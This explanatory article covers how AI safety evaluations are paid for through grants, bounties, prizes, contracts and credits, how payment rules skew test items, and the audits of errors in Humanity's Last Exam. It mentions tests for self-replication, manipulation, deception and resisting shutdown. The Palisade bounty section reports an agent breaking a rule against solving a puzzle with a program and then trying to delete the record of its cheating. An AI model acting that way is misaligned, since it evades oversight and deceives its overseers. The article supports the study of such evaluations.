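# Bounties and payments for AI safety evaluations, and the incentives they create

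## What a safety evaluation is and why companies buy them

A safety evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use evals to find out whether a new model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and whether it deceives its users or works around its instructions. They run many of these tests themselves and pay outsiders for the rest. Governments and charitable foundations also pay for this work. Academics and small firms write new tests, specialist laboratories run tests and report the results, and security researchers attack the safeguards of finished models. Funders pay them through grants, contracts, prizes and bounties (a bounty is a publicly offered payment for any submission that meets stated criteria). Each arrangement rewards somewhat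 different work. A company that pays for a test of its own model also has an interest in the result.

### The parts of an eval

In the simplest eval, a model answers a question and code compares the answer with a key. But many of the harms that worry safety researchers would take a long series of actions, so evaluators increasingly test *agents*, which are models that work through a job over many steps, using software tools and reacting to the results. The terms here follow Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A *task* is one problem with fixed inputs and a stated criterion of success. A *scaffold* is the software that lets a model act, by passing its commands to a computer and feeding the results back. A *grader* scores the model's work, and can be a few lines of code, a second model working from a written rubric, or a human expert. Because a model's output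 varies between runs, evaluators have it attempt each task several times, and each attempt is a *trial*.

A good safety test usually also needs a human comparison. A score of 40 percent shows more skill if professionals score 45 percent than if first-year students do. The score always reflects both the model and its scaffold, so a poorly designed scaffold can make a strong model look weak.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example in biology, cyberattack or autonomous action. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model could break into a corporate server without human help. The eval's author first writes a threat model, which describes who would do the harm and which steps a model would make easier. The author then picks one step, in this case finding a flaw in a web application and using it to read a private file. Next, the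 author sets up a small isolated network, installs an application with such a flaw, and puts a random string of characters in the private file. Security specialists call this format "capture the flag", and the string is the flag.

The model receives the server's address, the goal, a command line and a time limit. The grader checks whether the model's answer matches the flag. Before running anything, the author writes a reference solution, a list of commands that retrieves the flag, to prove that the task is solvable and the grader works. Several professional penetration testers attempt the same task, and the author records how many succeed and how long they need.

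If the model captures the flag in three trials out of ten, its success rate per attempt, *p*, is about 0.3, though this is a rough estimate with so few trials. An attacker can often try again, so a more useful figure is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. If the attempts are independent, pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which for ten attempts gives 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. A firm selling a customer-service agent would care instead about pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. Under the same assumption, this is *p*^*k*, or less than 3 percent for three attempts. An evaluator could therefore use the same ten trials to report a success rate of about 30 percent for one attempt or 97 percent for ten. Which figure is appropriate depends on the threat model, particularly on whether a failed attempt alerts the defender.

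Low scores need as much suspicion as high ones. Anthropic's engineers found that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. A team testing a product will notice because it wants the score to rise, but a team testing for dangerous capabilities hopes for a zero and has less reason to look for a fault. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes such a case from BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of the company's models got a bias score of 0, meaning no bias, because they were not answering the questions. Staff took the scores for progress until a colleague who had helped develop BBQ asked whether the models were answering at all.

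High scores can also mislead. In *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, a July 2024 call for proposals, Anthropic said that a high score on a safety test should lead experts to believe that a major incident could follow. It acknowledged that most tests had fallen short of this standard. After models did well on them, experts realised that doing well on that version of the test was not enough to worry them. Anthropic advised test developers to write between one and five tasks, run a model on them and read the full record of what the model did before writing any more.

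### Building, running and breaking

The phrase "paying for evals" covers at least three kinds of purchase, and the buyer gets something different from each, though people in the field often speak of them as one.

Someone who pays to *build* a test gets tasks, a grader, documentation, and perhaps a human baseline. The buyer can use the test on this year's model and, if it is still hard enough, on next year's. The 2024 call offered to pay for building such tests.

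Someone who pays to have tests *run* gets findings about a particular model at a particular time, normally as a written report. In an early example, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR, tested Anthropic's models for the ability to accumulate resources, copy themselves and become hard to shut down. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo is an evaluator with an interest in deeper access, but it is hard to dispute its point that a test at that stage cannot catch any harm the model did inside the company months earlier.

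Paying someone to break a safeguard buys something narrower, an example of failure in the form of a prompt or sequence of prompts that gets through. A safeguard is a technical measure or process meant to stop a model causing harm, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent. One working attack proves that the safeguard can fail, but a hundred unsuccessful attempts show only that those people did not find a way through in the time they had. A capability test measures something different, because a model may know how to do something very dangerous and still sit behind a filter that almost nobody can get past.

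In practice the work overlaps. Practitioners use the term *red teaming* for any adversarial probing of a model, whether to get past a safeguard or to find out what information the model can provide. By 2023 Anthropic was paying crowdworkers to talk with its models and try to draw out harmful replies. It had also begun to use national security specialists, who defined the threats, probed the model at length, and then helped turn what they learned into repeatable tests.

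### Who does the testing

When a company's own staff test its model, the testing is *first-party*. They know the model better than anyone and can see all of it, but their employer loses time and money if they find a reason to delay a launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, calls this a structural conflict of interest and describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early.

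*Contracted* testing is done by an outside organisation under an agreement with the company, whether or not the company pays for it. Anthropic reported in *Red teaming and model evaluations* that it had contracted with a third party to look for misuses of its model relevant to national security. METR has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and lists access and tokens (the units in which companies meter use of a model) among the things these companies have provided. The non-profit laboratory Transluce is taking no payment for a six-week project inside OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. An evaluator that refuses a fee can still depend on the company for nearly everything else the work requires. Most such agreements are one-off contracts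 whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues note that the company can substantially influence when the testing happens, what it covers and what is published.

*Fully independent* testing involves no agreement with the company. The tester uses the same product as the public, and the company has no right to edit the report. However, the tester typically sees a model's answers but not its internal workings, and cannot test unreleased models. Most third-party assessment of AI today relies on public information and public products.

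Government testers do not fit neatly into any of these groups. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are public bodies, but they need a company's cooperation to test a model before its release. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which the two bodies found safety problems that the developers fixed before launch. Whoever pays an evaluator may not be the one who gives it access. The term *third-party evaluator* means any organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or reviews its safety claims, regardless of who pays or who grants access.

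### Where the demand comes from

Much of the demand for tests comes from promises the companies have made. A *safety framework* is a company's published rules tying capability levels, as shown by evals, to required safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and in 2024 it used that policy to sort models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own security and safety requirements. A company with rules like these needs evidence about every threshold whenever it trains a substantially better model. In its 2024 call, Anthropic asked for tests of whether a model could "significantly enhance" the ability of experts or non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, whether it could do AI research at the level of a junior, median or expert engineer, and whether its hacking approached that of the most sophisticated attackers. None of these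 descriptions comes with a scoring rule, so test developers have to create one, and Anthropic was offering to pay for that work.

Companies also need safety evaluations for the *system card*, the report they publish with a model, which includes its safety test results. Each launch therefore requires new results. The cards frequently cite outside benchmarks and findings, some of which rest on information the company has not made public.

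Tests become less useful as models improve. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real faults in open-source software, rose from about 40 percent to more than 80 percent in a single year. That test measures ordinary programming, but the same thing happens to safety tests. A company that wants to show its model is below a dangerous threshold needs a test that the model fails, and each improvement in the model leaves fewer such tests. Tests also become less useful when their questions and answers circulate online, because these find their way into training data and a later model may be reciting from memory. According to the 2024 call, existing cybersecurity tests were often either too simple or had solutions readily available on the internet, and demand for good evals was "outpacing the supply".

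New evaluations arrive slowly partly because most of the people needed to build them work elsewhere. A biological-weapons test needs someone who knows which laboratory step stops amateurs. Some national-security work needs people with security clearances, who may then be unable to tell the company everything they found. Anthropic described the combination of deep subject knowledge with coding and AI experience as very rare, and it wanted to fund tools that would let experts write evals without programming. It also hoped eventually for regular trials with thousands of participants, some working with a model and some without, to measure how much difference the model makes. Even a more modest test takes a lot of work. BBQ, the bias test that misled Anthropic's staff, took eight people six months to develop, or about two person-years of work, and putting it into use then took one of the company's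 best engineers an uninterrupted week.

The argument from expertise is complicated by the fact that AI companies have most of the skill needed to get a model to perform near its limits. Anthropic expected its work with ARC to be straightforward, but it needed full-time scientific and engineering support, which took staff away from the company's own evaluations. ARC had also held back details of its method, as auditors commonly do to protect a test. After reading the final report, Anthropic's staff concluded that they could have helped ARC draw out more worrying behaviour if they had known what it was trying to do. This is the account of the company under test, and it conveniently supports closer involvement by the companies, but an outsider who gets less out of a model than a determined user would will still understate the danger.

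The remaining reason to buy an evaluation is the evaluator's independence rather than its skill. A company cannot publish all the evidence for its safety claims, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, and few people will take the claims on trust. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents outside evaluators as a way around this problem, because they see the confidential material and publish reasoned conclusions about the risk. Brundage and colleagues add a commercial motive, since customers, investors and insurers also want assurance from someone other than the seller. A company buying for this reason wants someone else to run the tests and report the results under their own name, so a better test that it runs privately is no substitute. It also gains little if outsiders regard the evaluator as its employee, so the terms of payment affect how useful the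 evaluation is to the company.

The trade in these services has grown up in about three years:

- By October 2023, ARC had tested Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities.
- In July 2024, Anthropic invited outside organisations to propose evals for it to fund.
- In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside staff who work inside a company with some of the access an employee has, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).
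- On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access.
- On 5 November 2026, METR published its findings on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.
- On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, on terms that safety researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) considered much narrower than Altman's pledge.

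## The ways outsiders are paid to build evaluations

Funders can't know in advance whether a new evaluation will be any good. The tasks may prove too easy, the grader may have a bug, or the answers may already be online. Payment methods differ mostly in who bears the loss when an evaluation fails. A grant funder pays before the work is finished and loses its money if the evaluation fails, whereas someone working for a bounty or prize may spend weeks and earn nothing. The terms can also determine who owns the finished evaluation and whether anyone else may use it.

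### Grants

In an open grant call, a funder announces the subjects it wants covered and pays the applicants whose proposals it chooses. Anthropic used an open call in July 2024, though its terms were closer to those of a customer trying out a supplier than to those of a grant.

The company's top priority was tests for its AI Safety Levels. These would cover weapons, hacking and AI research, as well as whether a model could acquire money and computing power, copy itself out of the company's control, manipulate people, or deceive its users to pursue its own goals. The company also wanted broader measurements, including tens of thousands of science questions and longer tasks that would challenge graduate students, tests in more languages, and tests of social effects such as dependence on AI. It also offered to fund tools for building evaluations, such as a large collection of sample answers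 with known scores for checking whether a model can reliably grade other models' work.

Anthropic gave applicants ten criteria for a good eval. It wanted a realistic threat model, a small first draft, and tests that were as hard as expert work, absent from training data, and easy to run. Subject experts should write or review the tasks, and their own scores should be available for comparison. The format should go beyond multiple choice, and the documentation should list known pitfalls. All else equal, Anthropic preferred 1,000 or 10,000 tasks to 100. The preference for more tasks conflicts with the criteria on expert involvement, because 10,000 expert-written tasks with expert scores would be very expensive. Anthropic said it also valued small, high-quality tests.

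The announcement mentioned only "a range of funding options". According to the application page, as quoted in The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*, a successful applicant would first build a proof of concept over a few weeks. If Anthropic liked it, the company would either expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the final product. The developer could still distribute or sell the test to others. A short pilot limits what both sides can lose, but a letter of intent is usually a statement of plans, not a sale.

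SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024) reported that Anthropic might invest in or acquire the most promising projects, and that it had hired a full-time coordinator. "Acquire" probably meant buying a finished test, not the organisation that made it, given the wording of the application page. SiliconANGLE also objected that researchers would have to fit their tests to safety levels Anthropic had defined, even if they disagreed with those levels. That is accurate for the first priority area but less so for the other two.

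Anthropic did not state a budget or name any grantees when it opened the call, and it appears never to have published a list of what it funded. It is therefore unknown which published tests, if any, came out of the programme.

Anthropic was much more open about terms in 2026, when it launched a $5 million programme for evals of how AI affects users' wellbeing. Grantees receive money, access to models and technical support. They work independently and must publish their evals as open-source projects that any developer can use. *Apply Now* (Vota, 2026) puts a typical grant at $500,000 to $1.5 million, so the programme could fund between three and ten teams. Anthropic will not veto or delay findings, and grantees must disclose the funding in everything they publish. Applications closed on 21 September, and Anthropic promised to tell applicants by 5 October whether it wanted a full proposal,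 so finished tests are probably some way off.

The advice to applicants had changed too. In 2024 Anthropic put difficulty first, but most of the criteria in its *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* concern how closely the test resembles real use and how reliable the grader is. Conversations should run over many turns, and a test of risks in a consumer chatbot should use that chatbot, not the programming interface. The test should penalise a model for refusing a reasonable request as well as for giving a harmful answer. Builders should check the automatic grader against human experts and report how often the two agree. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggested at least 100 items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single questions.

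This is partly because a wellbeing test does not need to be too hard for the model. But Anthropic asked in 2024 for tests to be kept out of training data, and the requirement to publish makes that harder.

Foundations make similar calls, though they have no models of their own to test. Open Philanthropy, a large US grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million in a call that was open to anyone and closed on 1 April 2025. It asked for agent tests that would ideally take world-class experts several days to complete, research on predicting what models will be able to do next, and ways to give outside testers secure access. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* explains that outsiders already had trouble getting access and that rising security requirements would make it harder.

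A commenter named Søren objected to the call as a whole, arguing that the companies' safety frameworks were "safety-washing" and that nobody could base a decision on tests such as Cybench, which measures hacking ability. The foundation's representative replied that companies were not the main audience for the results, and that Cybench was a useful if imperfect proxy for an ability central to the threat of cyberattack. He conceded that tests would need to be harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them. One advantage of foundation money is that it can pay for a test that no AI company would want to buy.

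In an earlier call, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.7 million over two years for the Center for Open Science to build a benchmark of how well language models evaluate, replicate and conduct research, and $517,693 over two years for a data-science benchmark led by three academics. Grants suit projects of this size because the team needs salaries long before it has anything to show. Anthropic hoped for trials with thousands of participants, which would need the same kind of funding.

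Companies can also pool their money. The AI Safety Fund dates from late 2023 and holds more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. One of its aims is to enable independent, standardised evaluations, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the same four companies founded. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, but said in June 2025 that it would wind down its own operations. A grantee doesn't work for any single company, but the four corporate contributors include most of the companies whose models it might want to test.

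### Bounties for single tasks

A task bounty pays for part of a test rather than for an attack on a safeguard. METR's *Bounty*, first posted in December 2023, set separate prices for ideas, specifications and finished tasks. An idea that METR developed further earned a one-in-ten chance of $200, worth $20 on average. A specification earned $200 if METR was excited by it, and had to describe the setup, the prompt, the steps to a solution and the scoring.

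For a finished task, METR at first paid three times the estimated cost of having a human do it. A task that would take an engineer on $100 an hour ten hours to complete was worth $3,000. METR might add 50 percent if the task tested an ability that its collection did not cover well. The later terms were simpler. METR offered at least $300 for each hour a professional would need, so the usual payment was

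payment = $300 × *h* × (1 + *b*),

where *h* is the number of hours and *b* is a bonus between 0 and 0.5. Time spent waiting for a computer did not count. METR might pay less for repeated steps, and for any part of the task that nobody had shown to work.

METR regarded checking as the main difficulty. An agent might fail a task because the instructions were ambiguous, or pass it through a shortcut the task's author had overlooked, and in either case the result would not show the agent's ability. Authors therefore had to find someone to attempt the task knowing only what was in the prompt. This tester worked at a normal pace, logged progress about every half-hour, and noted anything confusing. The author also wrote a walkthrough, a scoring guide and at least five sample results of varying quality. The author and tester decided how to split the bounty, and METR expected checking to be a substantial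 part of the work.

To reduce the risk of wasted work, METR offered to comment on a specification within a few days, and recommended that authors ask for comments at least once before building anything. Authors were also responsible for keeping their tasks secret. METR told them to post nothing about the tasks on the public web, to turn off ChatGPT's history, and to avoid other AI assistants that might train on what they typed.

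The programme paid out more than $100,000, roughly the price of 33 ten-hour tasks at the basic rate. Some of the resulting tasks went into HCAST, a collection that METR used in a well-known paper on how long a task AI agents can complete. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes one of them. In a reply there, one of the METR paper's authors said that METR had spent more than $150,000 paying people to attempt tasks so it could measure how long they take, in addition to the bounty. Good tasks were so expensive to create that the team had made about the minimum number needed for the statistical analysis, and the paper used 170.

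METR stopped taking submissions on 18 November 2024. *Pausing the Bounty* gives no reason, but it invites people who want to build tasks to do so as contractors. A likely factor is that the tasks METR needed were becoming too long for a bounty. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that even its expanded collection was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it, and that it had to design much longer tasks. Most of the original tasks had taken human contractors eight hours or less. At $300 an hour, a task that takes a professional 160 hours would cost $48,000 before any bonus, and the author would have to find a tester willing to spend a month on it without being sure of getting paid. Task bounties suit jobs that take a few hours or days, where variety matters and many authors can supply it.

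UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, opened its own bounty on 5 November 2024, less than two weeks before METR closed its programme. It wanted tests of autonomous abilities, such as whether a model can replicate itself across the internet, and scaffolds that would help it see the full extent of what models can do. UK AISI thanked METR for its guidance, but it divided the risk differently:

1. Applicants submitted a design, which the institute's technical staff reviewed. Because of higher-than-expected interest, the deadline moved from 30 November to 14 December.
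2. Staff gave feedback and chose who would go on, with decisions due by 19 January 2025. Everyone selected to build an eval received £2,000 for computing costs, whether or not the finished task succeeded.
3. Builders submitted their work by an agreed date, no later than 15 March 2025. The institute commented on drafts along the way.
4. The institute paid in full only for work that met its criteria. It expected to pay £100–200 per hour of development, or £3,000–15,000 for a successful task.

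METR paid for each hour a professional would need to solve the task, while the institute paid for each hour the author needed to build it. For a task that takes 40 hours to build and two hours to solve, METR would pay $600 at its basic rate, and the institute would pay £4,000–8,000. The institute's rule is therefore better for people who build short tasks with an elaborate setup, such as a realistic copy of a company network.

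The British institute has not published detailed results from its programme. Its page on the bounty omits the number of applicants, the winners and the total paid, so it is impossible to tell how many of the tasks were ever used to test a model.

### Prize contests

A prize contest also pays at the end, but it compares the entries with one another, so a good test can still earn nothing. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, ran the SafeBench contest for safety benchmarks from March 2024 with money from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Under the rules in its *$250K in Prizes*, entrants submitted a paper or a thorough write-up with source code. Code and data had to be public by default, with case-by-case decisions for benchmarks that dealt with a dangerous capability.

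The competition received nearly 100 entries and chose eight winners. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easily others could evaluate the measurements. Three winners received $50,000 each, and the other five received $100,000 in total. The prize money averaged about $2,500 per entry, less than METR paid for a single ten-hour task, and more than nine in ten entrants got nothing.

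Few people would build a benchmark for an average return like that, but the winners did not have to. The rules admitted any paper published after the contest opened, so researchers could enter work they were doing anyway. Two of the first-prize winners, AgentDojo and Cybench, were existing tests that the prize rewarded and brought attention to. AgentDojo, which tests how well agents withstand attacks, came from the company Invariant Labs and the university ETH Zurich. They released it in 2024 and presented it at a major machine-learning conference before the contest closed. Students and professors at two Stanford research centres built Cybench, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*.

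OscarD argues in *AI safety prizes* (2026) that prizes work well when nobody can predict who will succeed and a valid solution is easy to verify. The payer then spends money only on work that proved valuable. But he also warns that prizes give contestants a reason to hide early results from one another, that poorer researchers may be unable to fund their own work, and that the winning work might have been done without the prize. Benchmarks only partly meet his two conditions for a good prize. Anyone can run the code, but it takes expert judgement to decide whether a score is informative about safety, which is why SafeBench needed a panel. In a reply, a commenter, Austin, played down the importance of the prize's size and stressed finding entrants, giving them quick feedback and making it easy to take part.

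Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran something between a bounty and a contest for five weeks in August and September 2025 (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025, *Misalignment Bounty*). Entrants sent a prompt and a packaged computer environment in which an agent would do something its user had not intended. Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in each environment, a second model searched the records of these runs for real misbehaviour, and staff picked the most compelling cases. In the top entry, the agent broke a rule against solving a puzzle with a program and then tried to delete the file that recorded its cheating.

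Nine of the 295 submissions won prizes of $250 to $1,000, totalling $3,750. One criterion was "viral potential", because Palisade wanted examples that would raise public awareness. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that entrants could keep refining a scenario until the agent misbehaved, which differs from finding misbehaviour in ordinary use. They did not themselves test variations of the prompts. The programme gathered a large public set of demonstrations for little money, but it cannot show how often agents behave this way.

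Contests suit cheap, short demonstrations and public benchmarks whose authors already have a salary. They can also collect single questions. Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* describes such a contest for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, with a prize pool from the data company Scale AI. Contests are a poor fit for anything that has to stay secret.

### Contracts, licences and buying the test-maker

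A company that needs a secret test, or one built to its exact requirements, can hire someone to make it. OpenAI, for example, commissioned problems for FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI. The terms of such deals are seldom public, but Anthropic publishes its standard contract for suppliers, the *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024). The two sides first agree on a statement of work with a description and a fee. Anthropic inspects what the contractor delivers, and the contractor may invoice only for what Anthropic accepts. Anthropic then pays within 30 days. It can end the arrangement at any time, but it then owes a share of the price for unfinished work, which protects a contractor better than a bounty does.

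In exchange, Anthropic owns everything the contractor develops. The finished work is Anthropic's confidential information, and the contractor needs written approval to make a public statement about the agreement. This version of the standard contract took effect on 18 June 2024, 13 days before Anthropic invited test developers to distribute and sell their work to others. The contract covers all kinds of suppliers, and a deal for an eval may well have different terms. Still, Anthropic could use a test built under these terms to inform its decisions for years without anyone outside the company learning that the test exists.

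A developer who licenses an existing test or tool lets the buyer use it but keeps more control than by selling it. UK AISI offered either to buy scaffolds from developers or to license them. Under Anthropic's standard contract, a supplier who builds earlier work into a deliverable still owns that work, but Anthropic receives a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use it without further payment. In an earlier bounty for hard debugging problems, METR paid $60 an hour or $200 per example, whichever was greater, and said that it might separately buy the rights to submissions it particularly liked. Licensing works best for software that several buyers want, because the developer can recover the cost of building it more than once.

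Buying the test-maker outright makes sense for a company that wants the skill to build evaluations. Models quickly outgrow tests, and the company would get the people who can write next year's version as well as this year's test. But the team would then be testing its own employer's models, so the company would no longer get an independent opinion. Other companies might also hesitate to share confidential information with the team.

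### Free access and computing credits

A company can also support a test by giving outsiders free use of its models through a researcher access programme. The outsiders choose the subject and publish the results. *YourBench* (2025), a paper on generating custom test sets, thanks Anthropic for credits, Microsoft for models and computing, and three other firms for running models or covering the cost of doing so. The work also used a publicly funded supercomputer. Anthropic's credits came through its External Researcher Access Program, which is separate from the 2024 call, so thanks to Anthropic in a paper don't show that it commissioned the test.

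Credits for running models suit academics who have a salary and an idea for a test but cannot afford to run it many times on a dozen models. The credits do not pay for a virologist's time or for collecting human scores for comparison. A researcher who wants to repeat the test on next year's model will also need the same companies to grant credits again.

### The terms compared

In their public terms, several funders gave a price or a grant range but either didn't say who would own the test or left that to separate documents.

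| Payer | Deliverable | Sum | Owner of the result | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 call | New eval or tool, after a short pilot | Not disclosed | Developer may distribute or sell it; final terms not disclosed | No list of funded tests |
| Anthropic, 2026 wellbeing grants | Open-source eval | $5 million in total; typically $500,000–1.5 million each | Not stated; any developer may use it | Required |
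| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | Eval, research on methods, or access tools | $200,000–5 million per grant | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI Safety Fund (Frontier Model Forum) | Safety research, including evals | More than $10 million in total | Not stated | Not stated |
| METR, task bounty | Finished task with a record of checks | $300 per hour of solving time, plus up to 50% | Not stated | Authors had to keep tasks off the public web |
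| UK AISI, eval bounty | Finished task | £100–200 per hour of building time, plus £2,000 for computing | Set out in separate terms | No results on the programme's page |
| UK AISI, scaffolds | Working scaffold | Set out in separate terms | Institute if bought, developer if licensed | No results on the programme's page |
| Center for AI Safety, SafeBench | Benchmark with paper or write-up | $250,000 across eight winners | Not stated | Yes, with possible exceptions for dangerous capabilities |
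| Palisade (Turtayev and colleagues) | Prompt and packaged environment | $250–1,000 each; $3,750 in total | Not stated | Yes |
| Anthropic, standard contract | As agreed in each statement of work | As agreed | Anthropic | No, confidential by default |
| Anthropic, Microsoft and others, credits for *YourBench* | None specified | Not disclosed | Not stated | Yes |

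## How payment rules shape the test items people submit

A buyer can measure a test question's difficulty in minutes by giving it to a few leading models and counting how many fail. Checking that the question is *valid*, meaning that its answer key is correct and it measures the ability its author had in mind, takes far longer, and a specialist may need hours to confirm either. Buyers therefore tend to pay for difficulty, and people who write questions for money have good reason to focus on writing ones that models fail.

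### Paying for one quality out of two

Economists call this a multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. One of its examples is a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect her to drill the basic skills in the exam and neglect curiosity and good writing. Similarly, a factory worker paid a fixed sum per unit may make more units of poorer quality.

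In one of their models, a contractor renovates a house. The owner can see whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure care, and without some care the renovation is worthless. If the owner offers any bonus for finishing on time, the contractor does best by putting all his effort into speed. If the owner pays a fixed fee, the contractor gains nothing from favouring speed and is willing to divide his time as the owner asks. The best contract in this model therefore has no bonus, assuming the contractor will do some decent work without one.

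Most jobs are less extreme. For a worker who does not mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula for the best bonus reduces to

bonus per hour = *B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂,

where *B*₁ is the value to the buyer of another hour on the measured part of the job, *B*₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured part, and *s* is the time that each extra hour on the first takes away from the second. Suppose an extra hour spent making questions harder is worth $100 to the buyer but takes half an hour away from checking answers, and an hour of checking is worth $300. The formula gives 100 − 0.5 × 300 = −$50, so the buyer should pay nothing extra for difficulty.

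A buyer who can measure both qualities does not have this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts often tie pay to timely completion in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, but seldom do in home renovation.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The question contest for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is an unusually well-documented case because the organisers published their payment terms, and three groups, including the organisers, have since rechecked the answers. The exam is not a safety test, however, and the rules barred questions about weapons.

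Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, or $500,000 in all. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and those with more accepted questions would be listed higher. Contributors therefore competed for a fixed number of cash prizes, while their authorship credit grew with the number of questions they had accepted. Scale AI told contributors to avoid trick questions and to supply answers that other experts would accept, and judges could consider quality and novelty when awarding prizes.

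Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that each question was tested on several leading models before any human reviewed it. To pass, a question with an exact answer had to be one the models got wrong, and a multiple-choice question had to be one on which they did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these and suggested improvements, and the organisers and other experts made the final selection. However, reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

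One accepted question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gave oganesson, a element physicists have made only five atoms of. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that it may be too reactive to count as noble, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that named a gas found in nature would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question get accepted.

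### How the filter concentrates errors

A few wrong answer keys among the submissions can become a large share of the accepted questions. Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 (5 percent) have a wrong key. A sound question defeats the models 10 percent of the time. A question with a wrong key defeats them 95 percent of the time, because a model that answers correctly fails it. The filter then accepts:

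- 950 × 0.10 = 95 sound questions
- 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 wrongly keyed questions

One third of the accepted questions are wrong, even though authors made mistakes in only one out of 20 and nobody cheated. In general, if *w* is the share of submissions with a wrong key, *f* the chance that such a question passes the filter, and *d* the chance that a sound one does,

share wrong after the filter = *wf* / (*wf* + (1 − *w*)*d*).

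The problem gets worse as models improve. If stronger models fail only 2 percent of sound questions, the filter accepts 19 of those and the same 47.5 with wrong keys, so 71 percent of the accepted questions have wrong keys. Human reviewers can catch some of these errors, but in the original example they would have to catch about nine in ten of the wrong keys to bring the error rate back down to the submissions' 5 percent.

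A softer filter reduces the share of accepted questions with wrong answer keys. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of mathematics questions, accepted a question if no more than three of five models solved it. When some models independently reach the author's answer, that is evidence for the answer. If such a filter let through 40 percent of sound questions and every question with a wrong key, about 12 percent of the accepted questions in the example would have wrong keys. The Leipzig guidelines also ruled out questions that models fail for trivial reasons, such as mistaking a variable called π for the number. But a softer filter makes the test easier, so models will reach high scores on it sooner.

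### What the audits found

By July 2025 FutureHouse had checked HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using its own literature-search agent and independent specialists. It found that published research directly contradicted about 29 percent of the answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that about half had support in the literature and the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that it also released a smaller, vetted set. FutureHouse had been testing its own agents on HLE, so it had some interest in finding errors in the answer key.

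The organisers ran their own check and found fewer problems. In a revised version of their paper, Phan and colleagues reported a rate of expert disagreement with the answers of 15.4 percent overall and about 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. The rate in those three subjects rose to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's result, if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. They argued that experts disagree about as often on other tests of this difficulty. That may well be true, but it doesn't help anyone interpret a score. If all the disputed answers were wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score only about 85 percent.

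For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues from the Chinese company Alibaba then reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as released, repaired 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the explanation, which does not affect scores, and the team accepted a question as released only if it saw no serious ambiguity. The figures therefore do not mean that almost three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

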